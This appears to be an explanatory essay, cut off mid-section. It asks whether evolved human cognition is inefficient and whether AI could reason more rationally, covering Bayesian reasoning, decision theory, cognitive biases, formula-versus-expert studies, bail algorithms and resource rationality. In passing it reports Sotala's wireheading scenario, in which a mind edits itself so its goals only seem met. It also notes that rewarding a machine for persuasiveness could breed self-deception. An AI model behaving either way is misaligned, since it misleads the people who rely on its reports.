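# Is human cognition an inefficient information processor, and could AI be more rational?

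## What "rational" and "efficient" mean here

According to a long-running argument, machines could come to reason better than people do because the two have different origins. Natural selection shaped the human brain, and it favours fitness, meaning expected success in surviving and leaving descendants. It favours true beliefs only where they help with that. Engineers, by contrast, can build a machine specifically to process information well.

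The worry behind the argument dates back at least to 1881, when Charles Darwin wrote to William Graham that he doubted whether people could rely on what their brains tell them, since those brains descend from the brains of simpler animals, as the Institute of Art and Ideas recounts in *Our brains evolved to survive, not to find truth*. More recently, the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *How the Mind Works* that "our brains were shaped for fitness, not for truth," as quoted by the Evangelical Philosophical Society (2008). Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) surveys the advantages that digital minds might have over humans. One of its categories is human handicaps, which include limited computation and beliefs that people hold for social reasons.

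The argument bundles together four claims:

1. Natural selection did not aim at truth.
2. Human cognition is therefore inefficient.
3. Engineers can optimise machines for rationality.
4. A more rational machine would be better in other ways too, for example in its values.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Natural selection may not have favoured true beliefs as such, yet still have produced minds that get most everyday matters right using few resources. In that case, it doesn't follow that human cognition is inefficient. Or selection may have favoured true beliefs all along, and machines could still overtake people because computers can be given more hardware, while the skull limits the size of the brain. A machine might also reason superbly towards a goal that nobody else wants. Evidence for one claim usually doesn't support the others, though it is often presented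 as if it did.

### Two kinds of rationality

Epistemic rationality means forming beliefs that fit the evidence and tend to be true. Instrumental rationality means choosing the actions that best serve one's goals, given one's beliefs. In *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI whose essays helped found the forum LessWrong, compares epistemic rationality to drawing an accurate map of the world and instrumental rationality to steering the world where one wants it to go.

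A person can act rationally on a false belief, or irrationally despite having accurate beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes someone who wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle that she believes holds gin but that actually holds petrol. Mixing it with tonic makes sense given what she believes. The same entry describes a man who wants health above all but lights a cigarette out of habit. Even if he knows everything about smoking, he is acting against his strongest desire.

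A third case from that entry matters for the claim about values. A madman wants a nuclear war more than anything else and knows that pressing a certain button will start one. His belief is true and his action fits his goal, so neither definition gives grounds for calling him irrational. Some philosophers think a full account of what he ought to do would condemn the goal itself, but such an account needs a further theory about which goals are worth having.

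AI researchers use the word even more loosely. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023), a review of the field, found several competing definitions, many of them adapted from economics, philosophy and psychology. It also points out that designers seldom want an agent to be as rational as possible, partly because people may trust a machine more if it behaves somewhat like a person. The two-way split still works well enough in practice. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) applies it to medicine, where a system that assists doctors needs epistemic rationality to interpret the clinical data and instrumental rationality to recommend a treatment.

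### Bayes' rule and a positive test

Probability theory supplies the usual standard for epistemic rationality. A person's *prior* probability for a hypothesis is her confidence in it just before a piece of evidence comes in, and her *posterior* probability is her confidence just after, when she has learned that evidence and nothing else. *Bayes, Bayes' Theorem, Bayesian Approach to Philosophy of Science* sets out the rule that connects them. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

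P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, P(H | E) is the posterior, and P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The bottom term, P(E), is the probability of seeing the evidence at all, whether or not the hypothesis is true:

P(E) = P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)

Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it is right 97% of the time for sick and healthy people alike. A patient who tests positive has about a 3% chance of having the disease. Ben Gilburt, who uses this example in the blog post *Irrational AI* (2018), reports that many people immediately put the chance at 97%.

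The reason is easiest to see by counting people. Out of 100,000 people, 100 have the disease, and the test correctly flags 97 of them. The other 99,900 are healthy, but the test wrongly flags 3% of them, or 2,997. So 3,094 people test positive, and only 97 of them, or 3.1%, are sick. The formula gives the same answer: 0.97 × 0.001 divided by (0.97 × 0.001 + 0.03 × 0.999).

The positive result is still strong evidence, since it raised the probability about thirtyfold, but from a very low base. If the patient takes a second test whose errors are independent of the first's, and it is also positive, her chance of being ill rises to about 51%. A third positive would raise it to about 97%, the figure people wanted to give after the first.

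Someone who immediately answers 97% has left out how rare the disease is. Psychologists call a systematic departure from a stated standard of judgment a cognitive bias. Whether a judgment counts as biased therefore depends on the standard, and this one is demanding. Yudkowsky concedes in *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* that nobody can carry out the full Bayesian calculation on most real-world problems, because it requires too much computation. The same limit applies to computers.

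### Expected utility

Decision theory does the same job for instrumental rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the value of each possible outcome, weighted by how probable that outcome is if one performs the act, and added up:

EU(a) = Σ Pₐ(o) × U(o)

Pₐ(o) is the probability of outcome o given act a, U(o) is the utility of that outcome (a number for how strongly the agent prefers it), and Σ means the sum over all outcomes. The rule is to pick the act with the highest total.

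The entry's example is a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella is worth 5 to her, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry without it is worth 10. Taking the umbrella gives her 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

Suppose the numbers change but their order stays the same. Carrying the umbrella is now worth 4, getting wet is worth 2 and walking free and dry is worth 8. Leaving the umbrella scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it, so she should leave it at home. The forecast and her ranking of the three outcomes are the same. Only how much she values each one has changed, and the theory leaves that entirely to her. Her preferences don't have to be selfish, either. Someone who would rather give to charity than eat well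 can maximise expected utility by giving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes its subject as a "minimal account of rationality", one that sets aside which desires are appropriate.

Decision theorists also sometimes disagree about what the rule is. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box, which holds either $1 million or nothing, or take both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor put the million in only if she expected the player to take the closed box alone. Suppose her predictions are right 90% of the time, whichever choice the player makes. Evidential decision theorists treat the choice as evidence of what is in the closed box, so they calculate that taking it alone is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 on average, against $101,000 for taking both. Causal decision theorists reply that the money is already in the box or it isn't,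 so taking both always yields $1,000 more. An engineer who wanted to build a perfectly rational machine would have to decide which theory is right. Most everyday decisions don't raise the problem, because the two theories agree when the choice carries no information about the state of the world.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Neither formula can be applied directly to a forecaster whose reasoning is hidden, but anyone can check the forecasts against what happened. Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated confidence and how often the forecaster is right. Of the events a well-calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely, about 80% happen.

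The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and it rains on eight of them, she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on each wet day and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 on each dry day, for an average of 0.16. A second forecaster who says rain is certain every day scores 0 on the wet days and 1 on the dry ones, for an average of 0.20. Both expected rain every day and were right on eight days, but the second forecaster's score is worse because he claimed to be certain.

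Calibration alone is not very useful. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says "50%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people tell wet days from dry ones. Her Brier score is 0.25, while someone who could identify the wet days in advance would score close to 0. The Brier score therefore rewards knowledge as well as calibration. It is also hard to game, because a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she really believes.

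### How a large language model is made

Most of the present debate about rational machines concerns large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. In the first stage, pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, so that the piece that actually came next would have got a higher probability. The resulting model continues text well but is not yet a good assistant. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare alternative answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a second model that predicts human preferences, then adjust the LLM so that its answers score well with that model.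 Many developers add reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers or computer code that must pass a set of tests. A program marks each attempt, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. These stages set different targets, and it is an open question how closely any of them matches truth.

### Four meanings of efficiency

Calling a mind "inefficient" can mean at least four things: it is inaccurate, it is slow, it uses a lot of energy, or it needs a lot of data to learn. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

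The most familiar trade-off is between accuracy and speed. Pinker (2005), in *So How Does the Mind Work?*, remarks that there is little point in spending twenty minutes working out a shortcut that saves ten minutes of travel. In the disease test, answering "97%" takes no time but is wildly wrong, while the correct calculation takes a minute or two with a pencil. A person could also use a heuristic, a simple rule for judging or deciding that ignores some of the information. For example, the rule "if the disease is very rare, don't panic over one positive result" requires no arithmetic and is good enough for deciding whether to panic.

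A computer can finish a job faster but use more energy to do it. When only part of a job can be split among processors, each added processor speeds it up less than the one before. Under Amdahl's law, which Sotala gives, a job runs 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast on n processors as on one if a fraction f of the work can run in parallel. With f at 90% and a thousand processors, the job runs about ten times as fast. If all thousand draw full power throughout, it also uses about a hundred times the energy, and the answer is no more accurate.

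Efficiency can also be measured by how much data a learner needs. An LLM can draft a page in seconds, but *The Evolution of Language and Human Rationality* (2024) observes that it needs more training data to learn a language than any person could experience in many lifetimes. Children need far less, so the human brain looks very efficient on this measure. But it uses a lot of energy for its size. In *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, the philosophers Wilkins and Griffiths say it accounts for about 2% of body mass and about 20% of oxygen consumption. Whether that is a lot compared with a computer depends on what work the two are supposed to do.

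So the bare claim that human cognition is inefficient can't be assessed until someone names the measure, the task and the rival.

### The main positions

Pinker holds that natural selection favours truth only in part, because exactness takes time and energy and because false beliefs can win allies. Wilkins and Griffiths answer that, for commonsense beliefs at least, organisms gain fitness by tracking the truth. Defenders of the "interface theory of perception" go further than Pinker and argue that selection works against accurate perception.

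An essay in Quillette on Pinker's writing about rationality describes three positions on how well people reason. Meliorists think that human reasoning is worse than it could be. Panglossians assume that it is about as rational as possible, and doubt that errors in the laboratory reflect decisions in real life. Apologists accept that people make these errors but attribute them to limits on what a brain can compute. Resource rationality, which means making the best use of limited time, memory and computation, is closest to the Apologists' view.

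Sotala argues that a digital mind could overcome most if not all of the biases in human reasoning, either by rewriting its own algorithms or by never having had the biases. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists ten advantages of digital minds, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. Gilburt accepts that potential but expects real systems to fall short of it, because complete and unbiased data don't exist, computing power is expensive, and businesses build what is profitable.

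On values, one side expects that a mind that reasons well enough will arrive at good goals. The other defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The madman with his button is an example of the kind of agent they mean.

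## The case that machines could reason better than evolved minds

Sotala sorts the possible advantages of digital minds over human minds into four groups: hardware, self-improvement, cooperation and human handicaps. He uses "digital mind" to mean any mind that runs on a computer, whether an upload (a human mind copied into software) or an artificial general intelligence built from scratch.

Hardware advantages come from faster processors and more memory. Even a mind that thinks only 10% faster gains more than a month of extra thinking every year. Extra processors that can't make a mind faster might still let it follow more trains of thought at once or weigh more factors in a decision.

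Self-improvement could matter even more. A digital mind with access to its own source code could replace a poor method with a better one. Sotala illustrates the potential gains with ordinary software. Performance on one production-planning benchmark improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003, of which faster hardware contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms roughly 43,000. A digital mind might also design specialised modules for new kinds of problem, or edit out boredom and fatigue. Identical copies of such a mind that shared one goal would have no reason to free-ride on each other's work, and they could pass on skills directly.

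Bostrom's list, which AI Impacts reprints, overlaps heavily with Sotala's but says more about the limits of human thought. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything the brain does in under a second can involve no more than about a hundred sequential steps. The brain compensates by working massively in parallel, but many important algorithms can't be split up that way. Working memory holds only four or five chunks of information. People see easily because the brain has dedicated machinery for vision, but for engineering or programming they rely on general-purpose thinking that Bostrom calls "clunky". An AI could have dedicated machinery for those subjects too. Copies of a program could also pool what each had learned in the past hour, if they stored it in a common format. The rest of the list covers faster internal signals, more computing elements, hardware that doesn't tire,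 easier experiments on the mind's design, quick copying and shared goals.

Most of these advantages would make a mind more powerful without making its conclusions more accurate. The claim that machines could be more *rational* therefore rests mainly on the human handicaps, although Sotala expects better hardware to also help a digital mind avoid them.

### Where human reasoning falls short

Sotala describes three kinds of handicap: errors from limited computation and faulty heuristics, a habit of treating every mind as if it were human, and beliefs people hold because holding them is socially useful.

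Limited computation leads people to swap a hard question for an easier one without noticing. Someone who wants to know how much a company will grow in the next five years may instead think about how fast it has grown so far. This shortcut often works, but it fails when something is about to slow the company down, and people have to deliberately check for that. Sotala suggests that a digital mind could edit the shortcut so that it no longer accepted the quick answer unchecked.

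The best-known demonstration of this kind of error is the Linda problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. They told students about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second option. That option can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In general, P(A and B) can never be greater than P(A).

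Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how closely Linda resembles each description and report that as a probability. Adding "feminist" makes the description more like her, but less likely to be true. Other psychologists argue that many people reasonably take the question to mean something else. Either way, a program that calculated every answer from one consistent set of probabilities could not make the mistake of rating the longer description as more probable. An LLM doesn't work like that, so researchers have to test whether it makes this mistake.

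There is some evidence that the brain's limited computing power causes some of the errors in human reasoning. Sotala cites work by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West (1998), who found that people with higher general intelligence are less prone to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one had known it would happen. If limited capacity contributes to these biases, a machine with more capacity might suffer less from both.

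A narrower problem is that people attribute human ways of thinking to God or to an artificial intelligence, even when experimenters explicitly tell them not to. Sotala thinks this is because other people were possibly the most important thing in our ancestors' environment. Motives and beliefs are invisible, so the brain probably evolved a large set of tools for guessing them from subtle cues, and it applies the same tools to anything that seems to have a mind. These tools don't always work well even on people. For example, calm people tend to overestimate how much self-control they will have when they are angry or aroused. The difficulty may be mutual, because a new artificial mind might start out with no good model of human behaviour.

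Sotala worries more about socially useful beliefs. A person who sincerely expects to succeed may find it easier to attract allies, even if the expectation is wrong. The philosopher of science Samuel McKee, writing for the IAI, goes further and describes false beliefs as features of human survival, since a group can benefit from sharing them. Sotala adds that people may not be built to question their beliefs at all, and may instead invent respectable reasons for their first emotional reaction. If human reasoning favors popular or self-serving theories strongly enough, he writes, a mind without that bias could be "immensely more effective" at finding the correct ones. He offers this evolutionary explanation only as a proposal.

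### Why evolution might have left these faults

Three explanations are common, and they have different implications for anyone trying to build a better reasoner.

The psychologist Gary Marcus calls the mind a *kluge*, an engineer's word for a clumsy solution that works well enough. In his book *Kluge* (2008), he argues that evolution can only modify what already exists, so newer abilities such as deliberate reasoning are built on much older systems. Memory is his main example. A computer can retrieve an item directly from its known address, while human memory relies on cues, so what comes to mind depends on the setting and on what a person has been thinking about lately. Because people form beliefs from what they can recall, these circumstances also affect what they believe.

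The evolutionary biologist Telmo Pievani takes a similar view in *Flat Earthers on a Cruise*. He traces much irrationality to "evolutionary inertia", the survival of habits that suited animals needing to make fast decisions about food and threats. In his account, the quick, automatic system and the slow, deliberate one constantly interfere with each other, with neither fully in control. The deliberate system also has to work with information from the automatic one. So people prefer meat labelled 80% lean to meat labelled 20% fat, and they keep making some mistakes even when they recognize them.

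If the mind's flaws come from evolution's reuse of old parts, an engineer who starts from scratch has an obvious advantage. But this explanation is too easy to apply after the fact, because almost any flaw can be attributed to old parts. Engineers also build clumsy, improvised systems, and a program that many people have patched over many years may be no tidier than a brain.

The biologist Robert Trivers explains self-deception as an aid to deceiving others. Someone who knowingly lies has to keep the story straight and hide any nervousness, so a person who believes the lie is harder to catch. Natural selection could therefore favour people who deceive themselves, even though it makes their beliefs less accurate. On this view, more intelligence wouldn't necessarily remove the bias. A machine that gains nothing by persuading anyone has no use for self-deception, but a similar pressure could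 arise if its developers reward it for being convincing.

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offer a third explanation in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). They distinguish reasoning, in which a person is aware of both a conclusion and the grounds for it, from the unconscious inferences that people make all the time. They argue that the main function of reasoning is to produce and evaluate arguments in conversation, whereas most researchers assume that it evolved to improve the individual's own beliefs and decisions.

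In their evolutionary account, people depend on what others tell them, but speakers may lie or be mistaken. Listeners have to be careful about whom they trust, and therefore sometimes reject true and useful information. Arguments solve this problem because a speaker can show a doubtful listener that a claim follows from things the listener already accepts. Both sides benefit, and more reliable information gets through.

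If reasoning evolved to help people argue, they should do better in an argument than in a logic test and mostly look for reasons that support their own side. Both predictions have some support. In abstract logic problems, about 40% of participants fail to conclude "not p" from "if p then q" and "not q", yet people make the same inference easily when evaluating what someone has told them. In one study, nearly all the mock jurors could think of arguments against a verdict that differed from their own, whereas people in earlier studies had struggled to anticipate objections to their own views.

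Striking evidence comes from the Wason selection task. An experimenter lays out four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4, but nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule. Mercier and Sperber report that only about 10% of people solve the task alone, whereas participants who worked in groups reached 80% in one set of experiments.

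In the transcripts, most participants changed their minds only once someone had thoroughly convinced them that they were wrong, which suggests that they weren't simply going along with the cleverest member of the group. Sometimes nobody had the right answer at first, and the group put it together from partly correct ones. Extra motivation doesn't seem to explain the result either, because paying people for correct answers generally fails to improve their reasoning.

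But the large gains appear on problems with a demonstrably correct answer, and results for group work in general are mixed. When everyone in a group already agrees, discussion tends to harden their opinion, because each person adds reasons for it and nobody criticises those reasons. Jonathan Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument but replies that people later began using it for reflective thought and for decisions with serious consequences.

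Mercier and Sperber's theory helps the case for machines by supporting the claim that individuals reason poorly on their own. But it also means that a machine that beats a lone student on a logic problem hasn't yet beaten people at their best. A fairer comparison would be with several people who disagree and have time to argue.

### More intelligence doesn't remove own-side bias

Stanovich and West found little sign that people with higher general intelligence evaluate their own side's arguments more fairly. In one of their experiments, American students read crash statistics for a dangerous car and said whether the authorities should ban it. Many more of them wanted to ban a German car from American roads than an American car from German roads, even though the statistics were the same. Students with higher college entrance test scores showed about as much bias as the others. Mercier and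 Sperber, who cite this research, conclude that everybody seems to have the bias to some degree, whatever their intelligence or open-mindedness.

Different human faults seem to have different causes. Overconfidence declines with intelligence, which suggests that more computing power might help. Own-side bias hardly declines with intelligence, and clever people can use their intelligence to build better defences of what they already believe. Making a machine more capable wouldn't be enough to remove this bias, so its builders would have to find the cause and leave it out.

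### Simple formulas against experts

There is older, more practical evidence that machines can improve on human judgment, and it doesn't depend on any theory of evolution. Psychologists have compared *clinical* prediction, in which an expert weighs a set of facts about a person in her head, with *mechanical* prediction, in which a fixed rule combines the facts, often by adding up points.

Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty comparisons of expert predictions with those of statistical formulas. They covered outcomes such as success in training, reoffending after release from prison, and recovery from serious mental illness. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. The studies were few and varied, and Meehl counted results without combining them into a single estimate.

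*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues, compared experts' predictions with those made by formulas in 136 studies on health and human behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The rest showed no large difference. The formulas kept their advantage over experienced experts, and experts did relatively worse when they had information from an interview.

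One reason formulas can outperform experts is that a formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts, while an expert may be tired or give too much weight to one vivid detail. These formulas weren't intelligent in any ordinary sense, and many were simple enough to work through with a pencil. Their success suggests that people are particularly bad at combining many pieces of information in their heads, which is the kind of weakness the case for machines predicts.

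But researchers can compare formulas with human judgment only where they have records of past cases and the right answer eventually becomes known. People also had to choose which facts to collect and what to predict. Meehl himself pointed out that formulas can leave out obviously relevant facts. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, as he nearly always does. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will make a better prediction.

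The advantage doesn't appear everywhere in medicine, either. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules (2015)* covered rules that help doctors decide whether a patient has a disease, and concluded that they were rarely better than the doctors' own judgment. In general, whichever missed fewer sick patients, the rule or the doctor, also cleared fewer healthy people. Which is better then depends on how much worse it is to miss a disease than to raise a false alarm.

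### Judges, bail and algorithms

The most detailed modern comparison, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, used records of several hundred thousand bail cases in New York City, where judges decided whether to release defendants before trial. Judges there were legally required to consider the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk from the charge, the defendant's criminal record and similar facts, and then simulated what would have happened if it had made the decisions.

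In the simulation, the algorithm reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. The researchers also tested a version that kept the share of Black and Hispanic people among those jailed no higher than their share among all defendants. That version still reduced failures to appear by 23.0%, according to the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy digest human decisions and machine predictions*.

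Comparing a judge with an algorithm is hard because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done, and the judge may have jailed them for good reasons that the records don't contain. The researchers addressed part of this problem by relying on the courts' almost random assignment of cases, which meant that strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. They could start with the people a lenient judge had released, whose later behaviour was on record, and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail until it was as strict as a strict judge. They could then compare its results with the strict judge's.

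What looks like a judge's bad prediction may instead reflect concern for something other than court attendance, or facts that the records leave out. A report from the UChicago Crime Lab (2024) raises this objection about the same New York data. The economist Ashesh Rambachan developed a test for this, which checks whether a judge's decisions could fit the assumption that she predicts accurately and maximises her own expected utility. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan applied the test to 758,027 decisions and found that at least 32% of the judges failed it. That is strong evidence that a sizeable minority made real mistakes, but it doesn't show whether the others did. Rambachan also warns that better predictions wouldn't necessarily lead to a better outcome, because that depends on what the justice system is for.

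In practice, a judge usually sees the algorithm's recommendation and can overrule it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied this arrangement in a large mid-Atlantic US city. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge didn't look worse just for being more lenient. When judges overruled the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and nearly 70% did no better than a coin flip. On average, overruling raised the rate of misconduct before trial (missed court dates or new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

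The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They seem to have made good use of information it didn't have, and in a survey they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. The weaker judges paid too much attention to things that predict little, such as an address in another state. They also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. These results come from a working paper on one city, but they fit Meehl's example well, since most of the people who thought they had spotted a broken leg were wrong and a few were right.

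Not every algorithm does well, either. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have consulted in more than a million cases, uses over 130 variables that its maker doesn't disclose. Yet according to *Psychological AI*, it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

### What the case still has to show

The bail algorithm had a clear target and a large set of past cases to learn from. A machine that was better than people at general reasoning would also have to decide which questions matter, notice when its data are misleading, and cope with situations unlike any on record. Success at narrow prediction makes such a machine more plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone can build one.

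Sotala calls it an open question how far digital minds could realise the advantages he lists. Apart from those that depend on hardware, nearly all of them require a mind that is easy to understand and modify. He accepts that improving intelligence could be slow and difficult if it turns out to be a collection of special tricks with no simple theory behind it. Today's LLMs are easy to copy, but engineers can't pick out their biases and delete them one by one. They also learn largely from text written by people, with whatever errors it contains.

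Machines could also have faults of their own. One of Sotala's examples is *wireheading*, in which a mind edits itself so that its goals seem to have been met when they haven't. An uploaded person might escape grief by giving herself the delusion that her dead friends are still alive, and once she believed it, she might not want to undo the change. Humans can deceive themselves too, but they can't rewrite their own minds so directly. The case for machines therefore needs evidence that engineers can remove the human faults without introducing others that are just as bad, and neither the lists of advantages nor the record of simple formulas provides it.

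## The case that people reason well with limited resources

Many psychologists and computer scientists think at least some of the human errors cited in the case for machines come from limited resources rather than faults in design. People have limited computing power and often have to act before they have considered everything, so even the best method available to them will sometimes go wrong. On this view, someone who makes a mistake in a laboratory test reasons badly only if she could have done better overall with the same brain in the same time.

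### From bounded rationality to resource rationality

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon began this line of thought in two papers from 1955 and 1956, arguing that a rational decision strategy has to suit both the environment and the limits of the mind. Classical decision theory requires people to compare every option and take the best one. Simon suggested that they *satisfice*, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone who wants to win at least $5 and can choose among seven gambles. If every payoff of the second gamble lies between $5.50 and $9.75, she can take it without studying the other five. This saves effort, though she may miss a better gamble.

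Simon called his idea *bounded rationality* but never defined it precisely. In the talk *Humans*, the psychologist Griffiths (2019) describes a letter in which Simon explained that he had been vague deliberately, because he wanted people to think about alternatives to the classical theory. Researchers went on to use the term in two ways. Simon's followers looked for methods that work well for a limited mind. Those who followed Tversky and Kahneman used the term mainly to explain biases, often without specifying which limit caused which error.

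In 1990, the psychologist John Anderson took a more mathematical approach, which he called *rational analysis*. He would identify the problem a mental ability solves and the environment in which it does so, work out the best solution, and then check whether people behave that way. His best-known example is memory, which Marcus considers a kluge. Anderson and Lael Schooler found in 1991 that people are more likely to need a piece of information again if it has come up often or recently. The pattern held in newspaper headlines and in parents' speech to their children. A memory that makes frequent and recent items easy to retrieve therefore saves a lot of searching. A computer can fetch any item from a known address, but something still has to work out which item is relevant.

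Anderson assumed as little as possible about the mind's own limits, so his method couldn't explain errors that come from running out of time or capacity. Lieder and Griffiths added those limits. Their standard, *resource rationality*, picks out the strategy with the highest expected reward after subtracting the expected cost of thinking:

h* = argmax { E[reward | h] − E[cost | h] }, for h in H

H is the set of strategies the brain can carry out, E[…] is the expected value, and "argmax" means the strategy h for which the difference is largest. The cost term is mostly time and mental effort that the person could have spent on something else.

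But finding the best strategy also takes thought, possibly more than the original decision did. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people hardly ever have to solve the formula themselves, because evolution, childhood development and experience have already given them simple rules that they can use immediately. These processes have limits too, so Lieder and Griffiths don't expect the rules to be perfect. They also say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

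### How much thinking is worth it

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) studied how long a person should think before making a choice in *One and Done?*. One of their examples is a driver who can reach the airport by a bridge or a tunnel. She can't work out the traffic on every road, but she can imagine one plausible traffic pattern and see which route would be faster. Each imagined pattern is a *sample*. After one or more samples, she takes the route that was faster most often.

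Suppose each sample favours the better route 70% of the time, independently of the others. With one sample, she chooses correctly 70% of the time. With three, she chooses correctly if all three favour the better route or exactly two do:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Three samples therefore raise her accuracy to 78.4%, and eleven raise it to about 92%. Each additional pair of samples helps less than the pair before.

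Now suppose that choosing the better route is worth 1 and each sample costs c. One sample has a net value of 0.7 − c, and three have a net value of 0.784 − 3c. One sample is better than three whenever 2c is more than 0.084, which means whenever each sample costs more than 0.042. A faster machine could draw samples much more cheaply, and the best strategy would change:

| Samples | Chance of choosing the better route | Net value if each sample costs 0.05 | Net value if each costs 0.01 | Net value if each costs 0.001 |
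|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.650 | 0.690 | 0.699 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 0.634 | 0.754 | 0.781 |
| 11 | 92.2% | 0.372 | 0.812 | 0.911 |
| 31 | 99.0% | −0.560 | 0.680 | 0.959 |

If each sample subtracts 0.05 from the driver's payoff, she should go with her first thought. The best number of samples rises to eleven if each subtracts 0.01, and to thirty-one if each subtracts 0.001. Taking thirty-one samples at 0.05 each would lose her more than the right answer was worth. But a machine fast enough to lose only 0.001 per sample would give up more than a quarter of the value it could have had if it copied the human habit of taking one.

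Vul and colleagues used a harder version of this problem, in which the better option is only likely to pay off. If the bridge is faster on 70% of days, a driver who thinks forever and always chooses the bridge is still right only 70% of the time. A driver who relies on one sample is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and one who uses three is right about 61% of the time. More thinking helps less here because it can't remove the uncertainty in the traffic.

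They also accounted for the time that thinking takes away from acting. For example, a person might have 100 seconds to make as many two-way choices as she can, earning $1 for each correct one and losing nothing for mistakes. Each choice takes one second to carry out. If she guesses every time, she makes 100 choices and expects to earn $50. If she spends a second on one sample before each choice, she has time for only 50 choices, so she can't earn more than $50 even if she is always right. When a mistake costs as much as a correct answer earns, some thought is worthwhile, but one sample per choice is still best if acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling.

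People often behave as if they take very few samples. When one lever pays off 70% of the time and another 30%, many people pull the first lever on about 70% of trials, although they would earn more by always pulling it. Taking one sample per decision would produce this pattern, which psychologists call *probability matching*. Vul and colleagues found in 25 studies of the effect that people came closer to always choosing the better option when more money was at stake (a correlation of 0.61). People would do this if they weighed the effort of thinking against its benefits, although the studies also differed in many other ways.

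People's guesses about everyday quantities show a similar pattern. In one experiment, participants estimated the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median guess was close to the Bayesian answer, but individual guesses varied about as much as single samples would.

The model assumes that people's samples come from the right distribution. The driver has to imagine each traffic pattern roughly in proportion to how likely it is, given her evidence. If she imagines jams on the bridge too often because she was once stuck there, drawing more samples will make her mistake more consistent without correcting it.

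Other experiments compare people with the best strategy for their circumstances. In planning tasks that Lieder and Griffiths review, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of a decision and the time it took. Their choices about what to think about next matched the optimal strategy about 55% of the time. In some simple perceptual tasks, such as judging whether more dots are moving left or right, people collect too much evidence before answering. These results suggest that people use limited time well but imperfectly, at least in small tasks whose structure researchers fully understand.

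### Why a biased rule can predict better

The argument so far has been that careful thinking takes too much time and effort. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer goes further and argues that a simple rule can be more *accurate* than a complex one, even when time and effort are unlimited. He calls his position *ecological rationality*, which holds that a heuristic is rational if it fits the structure of the environment in which people use it.

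Statisticians explain how this can happen by dividing a prediction method's expected squared error into parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

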